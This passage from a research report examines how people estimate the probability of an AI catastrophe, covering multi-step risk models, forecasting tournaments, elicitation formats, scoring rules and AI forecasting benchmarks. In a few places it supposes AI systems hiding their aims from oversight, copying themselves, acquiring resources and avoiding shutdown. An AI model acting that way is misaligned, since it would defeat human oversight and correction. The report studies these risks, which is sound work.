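| Believer in a cultural plateau | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

All of these inputs are judgements too, and multiplying them magnifies disagreements. The optimist's and pessimist's probabilities differ by a factor of nine for each failure and by a factor of 6,561 for the result. Cappelen and his co-authors nevertheless think the strong optimist's view is unreasonable, because each way to survive faces serious obstacles. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance of working to keep the overall probability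 of catastrophe at 5% or below.

That is a useful check on claims that the risk is negligible. But the result isn't comparable with Carlsmith's 10%, because it covers a few thousand years instead of the period to 2070 and includes outcomes in which people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices.

The two approaches also tend to err in opposite directions when they leave something out. Carlsmith's steps describe one kind of catastrophe, so any other route, such as terrorists using AI to make a weapon, would add to the total probability. Cappelen and his co-authors list ways to survive, and their estimate of the probability of catastrophe would fall if they had missed any. They mention that one could add a category for other survival stories.

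In both approaches, the analyst has to consider shared causes at every step. Suppose the moderate optimist gives oversight a 50% chance of working because people usually catch faulty software. If alignment has already failed, the systems may be hiding their aims, and oversight might then work only 10% of the time. That change alone raises the total probability of catastrophe from 6.25% to 11.25%.

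### Writing the scenarios first

A tree can contain only failures that someone has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this the central obstacle to estimating catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Regulators assessing a new drug know what liver damage looks like and have to find out how often the drug causes it, but with AI they may not know what kind of harm to look for.

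Carpenter and colleagues propose a remedy based on an existing practice, in which the US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from detailed imaginary attacks. In one, a car bomb explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and spreads radioactive caesium downwind. Under the proposal, teams would write similar scenarios about AI. Separate teams of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would then estimate how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the process would repeat regularly.

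To describe total losses, they start from a standard insurance model:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of harmful events up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If events happen once every 50 years on average and cost $10 billion each, the expected loss is $200 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible events into those that have happened, those people have imagined and those nobody has imagined. Suppose each group has a true probability of 1% a year (an invented figure). An analyst who counts only past events will estimate the total at about 1%, and one who adds the imagined events will get about 2%. Writing more scenarios moves events out of the third group, but nobody can tell how many remain in it.

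Under certain assumptions about the resources needed to write and assess scenarios, they show that this process gives more complete and better-calibrated estimates than those based on past events alone. They also expect it to restrain pessimism, because an implausible story may look weaker once its writers have to spell out every cause and every chance to stop the catastrophe. But detail can also make a story seem more convincing, even though each added step makes that exact story less probable.

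Underwriters could measure some of the inputs, such as the value of the buildings in a city or the number of people who work there. Experiments can supply others. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2024 RAND study in which teams played terrorists planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to whether their plans would work. The study tested one step in one scenario with the models of the time, and newer models could change the result. Underwriters would still have to judge how often anyone would attempt such an attack and whether it would get past every defence. *Dark Speculation* proposes a way to produce these estimates but doesn't give a probability of an AI catastrophe.

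## What forecasters and experts add by judgement

Underwriters who price insurance against a hypothetical attack have to judge probabilities that nobody can measure, as does anyone who estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it. Forecasters have methods for making such judgements more carefully. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute has tried several of them on catastrophes that have never happened.

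### How to start on a rare event

A forecaster usually starts with a base rate and adjusts it for the case. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* uses natural pandemics as an example. Centuries of records give a base rate for major plagues of about 25% per century, or about 20% for the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. Medicine is better now than in most of those centuries, so the figure should be lower. On a question of this kind, experts gave 8% and superforecasters 4%. Both groups had to judge how much to adjust, but a shared base rate kept their estimates within a factor of two.

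An event without a base rate can still have parts that are easier to think about. A forecaster can give each part a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, as Carlsmith did for AI, and then check whether her figures fit together. Hadshar, who summarised the institute's AI results, reports that 78 superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.225% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median was 1% on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070. Someone who held both beliefs could give AGI by 2070 a probability of at most 22.5%, because a higher figure multiplied by 1% would exceed 0.225%. Yet their typical date for an advanced AI system was 2060, which suggests a probability nearer 50%. This doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, because the definitions differed and medians of separate answers don't have to fit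 together. But a forecaster who found the same mismatch in her own answers would know that at least one of them was wrong.

A forecaster can also compare the event with others whose probability she knows. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist and the institute's research director, tried this on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez. Rodriguez guessed that a person in the United States has less than a one in a million chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting. Karger told her the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000. She thought stings probably kill more people than lightning does, so she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. According to Karger, the right answer is about 1 in 50,000.

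One comparison moved her estimate from at least 20 times too low to within a factor of 1.4 of the correct figure. It helped because she already had some idea of how the risk from stings compares with the risk from lightning. Few people have any idea whether AI is more or less likely to kill everyone than lightning is to kill a particular person, so the same comparison would give them a sense of scale but wouldn't help them judge where AI belongs on it.

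### Five answers and three ways to combine them

When several people have made estimates, someone has to combine them. Suppose five forecasters put the probability of a catastrophe at one in a million, 0.1%, 1%, 3% and 20% (invented figures). The mean is the ordinary average, and the median is the middle answer. For the mean of the log odds, one averages the logarithms of the five forecasters' odds and converts the result back into a probability. This is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, which Freitas-Groff used for his reference classes.

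| Rule | Combined probability | If the lowest answer were one in a billion | If the highest answer were 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.8% | 4.8% | 12.8% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Mean of log odds | 0.24% | 0.06% | 0.34% |

The same five answers give results that differ by a factor of 20, depending on how they are combined. The mean depends mostly on the most worried forecaster. The mean of the log odds can depend heavily on the least worried. If she changed her answer from one in a million to one in a billion, which she might do without much thought, the result would fall to a quarter of what it was. The median ignores both of them, which protects it from careless answers but also hides real alarm. If the two highest forecasters both raised their answers to 90%, the median would still be 1%.

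As with the reference classes, the mean is the better rule if the five hold rival views of the danger, and the mean of the log odds is better if they differ only through random error. With a catastrophe, it is often unclear which of these explains the disagreement.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the median of its tournament forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasters by about one standard deviation. That is a good reason to combine forecasts, but it doesn't show which method of combining them is best when they range from one in a million to 20%.

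### The tournament of 2022

Karger and Philip Tetlock planned the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament after Ord published his estimates and COVID-19 made pandemics a pressing subject. They had found no systematic survey of what a large group of people thought about such risks. The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, roughly half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate change or biological risks.

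The organisers spent about six months writing definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to extinction. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000.

Participants went through four stages. They first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate teams and revised their answers. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth, each team read the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage and wrote more than five million words in total.

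The organisers set money aside to reward accurate short-term forecasts in 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule, and paid prizes for the explanations that teammates voted most useful. But a small payment in 2100 would give participants little incentive. For the long-term questions, the organisers therefore used what they call reciprocal scoring, in which participants also had to predict what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The organisers could score those predictions straight away.

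Karger and his colleagues tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, who answered short-term questions in three groups of 500. The first group was not rewarded for accuracy, the second was paid under a proper scoring rule, and the third was paid for predicting what superforecasters would say. The second and third groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the first.

The method works only if the people whose answers participants must predict are accurate. If every superforecaster had overlooked the same danger, a participant who noticed it would score better by leaving it out of her prediction. The organisers therefore also asked participants for their own beliefs, without offering a reward, and based their main results on those answers.

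The table gives median forecasts for events by 2100. They come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the readers' discussion of it, Hadshar, and 80,000 Hours. For AI and for nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that hazard.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
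| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from asteroids and similar natural causes | 0.0043% | 0.004% |

Both groups put the total risk of extinction well below Ord's 1 in 6, though his figure covers the period to 2120 and includes catastrophes that cause permanent losses without killing everyone.

The two groups agreed about asteroids (last row), where they could use a long record, but disagreed about weapons and AI, where they had no such record. The gap therefore can't be explained by experts giving higher figures for everything.

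Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives a rough idea of how likely the group thought an AI catastrophe would be to kill almost everyone. The ratios are 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts, so the groups disagreed mainly about how likely such a catastrophe is. For nuclear war, the superforecasters' ratio is about 2%. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI seemed more likely to cause extinction because it could deliberately hunt down survivors.

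The gap over AI was also proportionally much wider for the near future. The experts' median for extinction by 2030 was 0.02%, 200 times the superforecasters' one in a million. The ratio was about 37 for extinction by 2050 and about 8 for extinction by 2100.

Karger thinks that whether ratios or differences matter more depends on the decision. The experts' probability of AI extinction is less than three percentage points higher than the forecasters', but someone who multiplies the probability by the harm will get an answer eight times as large with the experts' figure. An official who wants to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe below 5% needs to know whether it starts at 12% or 2%.

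### Who took part

Analysts chose the experts from about 500 volunteers based on their publications and work history. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to arguments about the end of the world.

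Selection could also have narrowed the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. Karger suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, which would have left the more worried superforecasters in the tournament. He warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' medians, since both groups could be wrong in the same direction.

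People who gave high estimates for one hazard tended to give high estimates for the others. This may be reasonable, because a world that handles nuclear weapons badly may also handle pathogens badly, and advanced AI could make both more dangerous. Some people may also simply be more pessimistic. Karger doesn't think the results can distinguish between these explanations.

### Few people changed their minds

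Before any discussion, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 6%, and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger isn't sure the discussion caused even this change, because AI safety was getting more attention in the news at the time.

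Participants have described why the arguments had so little effect. In one exchange that Karger read, an expert cited Ord's figures and a superforecaster replied that these were only one philosopher's opinion. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, wrote on LessWrong that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also thought 59 questions were too many, and would rather have argued about a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI might surpass people. He made progress with someone who doubted that an AI could understand causality by pointing him to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Another participant said replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten what he was thinking.

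Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, consider another possible explanation for the lack of movement, which is that participants were looking for support for what they already believed rather than carefully updating on evidence by Bayes' rule. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the distant future, which can't be checked soon. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

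The lack of movement is weak evidence of bias by itself, because people with very different priors can agree about every argument and still end up far apart. The pattern over time can also be explained without bias, since someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after 2040 should give ordinary forecasts for 2024. The overestimates of other people's worry are harder to explain without bias, because participants could have asked their teammates.

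Those who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates themselves. In the top fifth by reciprocal score, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among experts. This is only tentative evidence that the most perceptive participants were the least worried. The groups had just 16 and 5 members, and Hadshar points out that superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another, so they may already have known what the others would say.

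All these figures also date from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. On Metaculus, the estimate for an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% a year later. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked a few tournament participants again in May 2023, most of them kept their old answers. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 short-term questions, so their later record doesn't show which group to believe.

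### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public recruited online. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI by the same date, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures.

The researchers then showed the same people eight to ten events of known probability, such as death by lightning, and asked for answers as odds of the form "1 in X" instead of percentages. The median for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, even though the respondents had received no new information about AI, pathogens or nuclear weapons. The median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

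Asking for estimates as percentages may push them up. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely may choose 1% or 2% because those are the lowest whole numbers above zero. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she was an optimist about whether AI would kill everyone and then put the probability at about 15%.

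The list of examples may have lowered estimates just as artificially. In a follow-up survey, the researchers removed the least probable event from the list, and several people again chose the lowest figure available. They may have meant only "as unlikely as anything here". Because the researchers had changed the format and added the examples at the same time, readers of the institute's announcement disagreed about which had the larger effect. One reader proposed testing this with an experiment that would pair percentages with very improbable examples and odds with much more likely ones.

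Neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million can safely be taken as what the public believes. It matters more whether changing the question's format also shifts experts' answers. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, because experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A reader replied that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. Even a 100-fold reduction would turn the AI experts' 3% into 0.03%. When Karger gave his interview, the institute had not yet tried the experiment on either group.

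Researchers can test ways of asking people for small probabilities by using events whose frequency is known, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. Karger described an experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking had produced more accurate answers than others, though only a few hundred people had taken part by then. In a discussion of the institute's plans, *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts*, a reader suggested recalculating the tournament's results without the people who handle small probabilities badly. That would correct for errors of scale, but someone who understands what one in a million means may still not know whether it applies to AI.

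Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, compared two formats for forecasting ordinary quantities such as an exchange rate. Each of the 1,147 participants used both formats at different times. In one, they gave a probability for each range of values. In the other, they gave quantiles, such as the value they thought the rate had a 5% chance of being at or below. With quantiles, a person's accuracy in the first survey was a much better guide to their accuracy in the last (a correlation of 0.58, against 0.26 with probabilities). Forecasters could use quantiles for the number of people AI will kill by 2100, but the highest quantile in the study was 95%. With the same limit, anyone who gives extinction a probability below 5% would leave it out of their answer.

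### Sceptics and worried experts

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again to find out why people disagree about AI. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and other people in effective altruism had recommended the worried experts. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried expert spent 31.

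Sceptics and worried experts estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried experts' from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding can't explain much of the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

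Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of sceptic and worried expert, the researchers calculated that the answer would reduce the gap between the two estimates from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points on average, or by about 5%.

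Part of the reason is mathematical. Someone whose probabilities are consistent can't expect new evidence to raise or lower her estimate on average, because if she expected to be less worried in 2030, she should be less worried now. Suppose, using invented figures, that a worried expert puts the risk at 20% and gives METR's finding a 40% chance. Her estimate would rise to 32% with the finding and fall to 12% without it, so on average she expects to stay at 20%. The sceptics in the study gave the finding about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. A sceptic would therefore expect her estimate to fall to about 12%, while she would expect his to rise to about 0.45%.

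Both expect the gap to narrow, but only because they disagree about how likely the finding is. If they gave it the same probability, neither could expect any narrowing on average, however dramatic the finding. So a short-term question can be expected to bring people closer together only if they disagree about its answer, and in the tournament the people most and least worried about AI gave similar answers to most of the 45 shorter-term questions. The expected narrowing is also an average of large changes in opposite directions. In this example, the gap falls to about 12 percentage points if METR finds nothing and grows to 31 if METR makes the finding.

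The two groups wanted different evidence, so evidence that answered one group's doubts would often not have persuaded the other. The worried experts' best questions were mostly about whether researchers could make AI systems pursue acceptable aims. The sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and actual demonstrations of AI systems seeking power, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps.

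The sceptics and the worried experts were much closer about the distant future. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried experts' was 40%. The sceptics seem to expect much the same kinds of trouble but later, though the wider set of outcomes may also have narrowed the gap. A sceptic who thinks that AI could make people miserable without killing them would have moved towards the other group even if the question had covered only a century.

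The sceptics and the worried experts disagreed partly because they chose different reference classes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, neither group had moved far towards the other's view.

For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect peers they trust to change their minds only in response to important new information, though people may also want to fit in. Either way, the members of a group don't reach their estimates independently, so combining 11 answers cancels the errors they make separately but can't remove an error they have picked up from each other.

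## Whether accuracy on rare events can be tested

Forecasters who share an error can often find it by comparing their forecasts with what happens. This is impossible for extinction, but possible for less severe events that are also very unlikely. If a forecaster gave thousands of events a probability of 1 in 1,000, and about 1 in 1,000 of them happened, she at least knows how to use small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone could collect enough forecasts to check this.

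### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes two imaginary forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The accurate forecaster always reports the true probability. The cautious forecaster does the same, except that she reports 1% for any event less likely than that. She therefore exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000.

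Narayanan and Kapoor compare an accurate forecaster with one who overestimates tail risks. They estimate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for the accurate one to have a 95% chance of the better average score under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that a habit of overestimating tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

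The numbers are so large because the cautious forecaster's habit affects only one event in 100 and worsens her score very little each time. Her average loss per event is roughly 0.01² under the logarithmic score and 0.01³ under the Brier score. Luck makes the scores vary far more, with a variance of about 0.1 per event. Averaging out the luck takes around 1/0.01⁴, or a hundred million, forecasts for the logarithmic score and 1/0.01⁶, or a trillion, for the Brier score. These are rough estimates, and a fuller calculation gives about two billion for the logarithmic score.

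But most of the luck in this example comes from the two forecasters answering different questions. One may happen to get events that are almost certain, while the other gets events as unpredictable as coin tosses, on which even someone who knows the true probability has a logarithmic penalty of 0.69. Tournament organisers can avoid this by giving everyone the same questions.

### When both answer the same questions

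The calculation below is approximate and is this report's own. It uses Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions, except that it takes both forecasters to answer the same questions and the events to be independent. Let e be the lowest probability the cautious forecaster gives, 0.01, and let p be the true probability of an event.

If p is above e, the forecasters say the same thing and get the same score, so luck on these questions can't separate them. If p is below e and the event doesn't happen, the accurate forecaster gains about e − p on the logarithmic score. If it does happen, she loses ln(e/p), because she gave it the lower probability. Her expected gain on the question is therefore about

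(e − p) − p × ln(e/p)

The average gain over all questions, including the 99% on which it is zero, is e²/4, or 0.000025 per question. The variance comes almost entirely from the few unlikely events that happen. It is the average of p × (ln(e/p))², which is also about e²/4.

After N questions, the accurate forecaster's expected lead is Ne²/4 and its standard deviation is the square root of that. She has a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations, which means that

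√N × e/2 = 1.645

This gives N ≈ 108,000, about a thousandth of Narayanan and Kapoor's figure. The same method gives about 80,000 for the Brier score instead of a trillion. The accurate forecaster's lead is much smaller on the Brier score, but the random variation that could obscure it is also much smaller.

Most of these questions don't help to distinguish the forecasters, who agree on 99 out of 100. An organiser could select the useful ones in advance by choosing those to which the cautious forecaster gives exactly 1%. If every true probability is below 1%, the expected gain and the variance per question are both about e/4, and N falls to about 1,080. The cautious forecaster's answers imply that about 11 of the 1,080 events will happen, but on average only about five will.

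The 1.645 comes from a bell-shaped curve, which is only a rough approximation with so few events. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) warn in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that it is unreliable for probabilities close to zero. Counting the possible numbers of events directly raises the requirements to about 140,000 mixed questions or 1,400 unlikely ones. An organiser who wants a good chance of a statistically significant lead, rather than just any lead, needs about four times as many questions.

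Serafini and colleagues illustrate this by dividing a region into 10,000 cells, each covering a small area, a range of magnitudes and a period of time. One forecast gives each cell a 1 in 1,000 chance of an earthquake, and the other gives it a third of that. Their test favours the higher forecast only if more than 12 cells have an earthquake, and the lower one only if fewer than two do. The higher forecast implies about 10 earthquakes and the lower one about 3, so the result will usually be inconclusive even if one of the forecasts is exactly right.

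Testing forecasts of smaller probabilities takes more questions. Suppose a forecaster says 1 in 1,000 for events whose true probability is one in a million. By the 3/n rule for quiet years, about 3,000 questions without an event would be strong evidence that her forecasts were too high. If she said one in a million when the truth was one in a billion, it would take about three million. The questions also have to be independent. A thousand questions about whether the same war will spread to different towns may all depend on one ceasefire.

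### Which score to use

Even with enough questions, the choice of score affects which forecaster does better. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1 in 1,000. On the Brier score, a forecaster who calls the event impossible will on average beat one who puts it above 1 in 500, because the score depends on the absolute distance from the true probability. On the logarithmic score, the forecaster who called it impossible gets an infinite penalty the first time such an event happens. *The problem with the Brier score* concludes from such examples that the Brier score can't be trusted to pick the better of two forecasts. That is too strong for many purposes, since the true probability still gets the best expected score. But a forecaster who ignores rare disasters can do well on the Brier score, and officials who rely on those forecasts may discover the error too late.

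Earthquake scientists have also used a score based on gambling, in which each forecaster's reward depends on what the others forecast. Serafini and colleagues prove that this score is not proper when three or more forecasters compete. If most of them overestimate a small risk, a forecaster who underestimates it can expect to score higher than one who knows the true probability.

Narayanan and Kapoor see a different problem with the logarithmic score. It penalizes forecasts that are much too low so heavily that they think a forecaster with only a range in mind will choose a figure near the top. If she thinks 0.001% and 1% are equally likely to be right, her best report is the average, about 0.5%. That looks high on a logarithmic scale, but it is also the credence she should have, so the score doesn't reward her for exaggerating.

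People can detect a habit of exaggerating small risks, at least down to about 1 in 1,000. This answers one suspicion about forecasters who give high estimates for AI risk, but not Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection, that skill may not carry over to an event unlike any before it. A forecaster can learn which storms and coups to give a 1 in 1,000 chance by studying records of past ones, but an unprecedented event has no such records. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledge that feedback about existential risk comes slowly and that good short-term substitutes for the long-term questions are hard to find.

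### The tournament's first results

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was partly an attempt to find such questions. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had been resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

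Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the result that AI systems achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
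| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by a likelihood ratio of about 65. But one burst of progress in language models could explain them all, so the true ratio may be closer to the 2 to 4 that each result gives alone. The results are also evidence about only one step in the argument for catastrophe, how soon AI becomes powerful, and not about whether people will be able to control it.

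The experts were not better than the superforecasters at judging new technology in general. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts more so. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

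Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so judgement could add little. The comparison is a poor test of people who worry about a sudden break with the past, because the rules will do well every year until the break comes.

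The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by short-term accuracy and found almost no correlation between accuracy and estimates of any long-term risk it examined. The most accurate forecasters did not give unusually high or low estimates.

Skill at estimating small probabilities may still make a difference, but 38 questions could hardly have revealed it. Even if all 38 had been about events with almost no chance of happening, a forecaster who always said 1% would have lost only 0.38 points in total on the logarithmic score. The difference between saying 70% and 30% on a single question is 0.85 points. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, but they are still far too few to test this skill.

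### Machines that can answer thousands of questions

A person can't easily make 1,400 careful forecasts of unlikely events. AI systems don't have this limit, so if they forecast well, researchers could test them much more thoroughly than they can test people.

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test. Every two weeks, AI systems receive 1,000 questions about future events, so the answers can't be in their training data. Some questions come from prediction markets. Others come from regularly updated data, such as the number of protests in Niger, and cover eight dates from a week to ten years ahead. Half of the 1,000 questions combine two ordinary ones and require a probability for every combination of answers. Combining questions easily produces small probabilities, because two independent events with a 5% chance each have only a 0.25% chance of both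 happening. If, for illustration, one question in 20 had a true probability below 1%, a year of these sets would contain about 1,300 such questions, although many would depend on the same events.

In 2024 the superforecasters clearly beat every language model on 200 of the questions, and the best models did only about as well as the general public. By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For the best of these systems, from Cassi AI, the comparison gave a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance 41% of the time.

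The comparison has the same weakness as Narayanan and Kapoor's thought experiment. The superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, and according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the newest systems have answered none of the same questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, which removes some of the luck, but the adjustment is an estimate. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objects in *Not So Fast* that the systems are being compared with human forecasts from a single past period. The institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable with time and plans to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026.

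Early results have also been unstable. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary table in March 2026, but only one still did in April, after more questions had resolved.

On market questions, some of the systems' accuracy may come from the market. ForecastBench gives them the current price, which already combines many people's judgements. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters the benchmark had tested by 11 August 2026, including the superforecasters, had beaten that price by more than luck could explain. A system that repeated the price would therefore have looked excellent, but anyone forecasting extinction has no such price to copy.

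Competitions give people and machines the same questions at the same time. In February, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup. This is strong evidence that AI can compete with good human forecasters on ordinary questions. But Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with one of the competing companies, describes such results as more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests.

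Neither ForecastBench nor the cup yet provides much evidence about accuracy on rare events. Early in 2026, the superforecasters' lead on ForecastBench was 0.017 Brier points. A system that gave a 1% probability to an event with almost no chance of happening would lose only 0.0001 points, about 1/170 of that lead. Two systems could have the same overall score even if one overestimated every tiny risk by a factor of 10,000. To measure this accuracy, researchers would have to score questions about unlikely events separately, preferably with the logarithmic score.

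### Replaying the past and simulated worlds

Developers can also test an AI system on questions whose answers are already known, by giving it only the information available at the time. This could provide thousands of rare events at once, and even test forecasts made decades ahead, but it is difficult to keep the answers out of the information the system sees. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes one system that slightly beat the superforecasters on past ForecastBench rounds, with a Brier score of 0.108 against 0.111. Its developers found that 1.65% of its search results contained information from after the forecast date. For rare events even a small leak could be serious, because the system would learn from a single article about a disaster which of 1,000 unlikely events had happened.

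Testing forecasts in simulated worlds avoids the leak. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes how researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute use Freeciv, a computer game in which players build rival empires. They can return to a saved game and play it forward many times to see the range of outcomes, which is impossible with the real world. If one empire collapses in 10 of 10,000 replays, they know the probability was about 1 in 1,000 and can compare it directly with a system's forecast.

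Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested how language models forecast extremes, using the game and several real datasets. Besides yes-or-no forecasts, they asked for ranges, including a high value that the model thought had only a 10% chance of being exceeded. In one test, models saw 12 weeks of measles case counts from an American state, recorded before vaccination began, and forecast the following months. More capable models tended to be more accurate two weeks ahead (the rank correlation between capability and accuracy was 0.64) but less accurate 20 weeks ahead (−0.41).

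The more capable models did worse because they detected exponential growth in cases and raised their high values to match, but most epidemics then peaked and declined. The more capable models did better again on artificial data that grew in a straight line before a crash. In forecasts of Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might end the inflation but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

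Yes-or-no questions didn't reveal the problem. In the Freeciv tests, more capable models did worse on ranges but had better Brier scores. So a leaderboard based on yes-or-no questions could lead someone to pick the wrong model for judging how bad an epidemic might get. The result may not apply to the systems that win competitions, since the models in most of these tests were given only numbers and had little time to reason. Telling them that the measles figures described a communicable disease reduced the correlation at 20 weeks to −0.08. The tests also covered 10% tails, and those outcomes are far more likely than 1-in-1,000 events.

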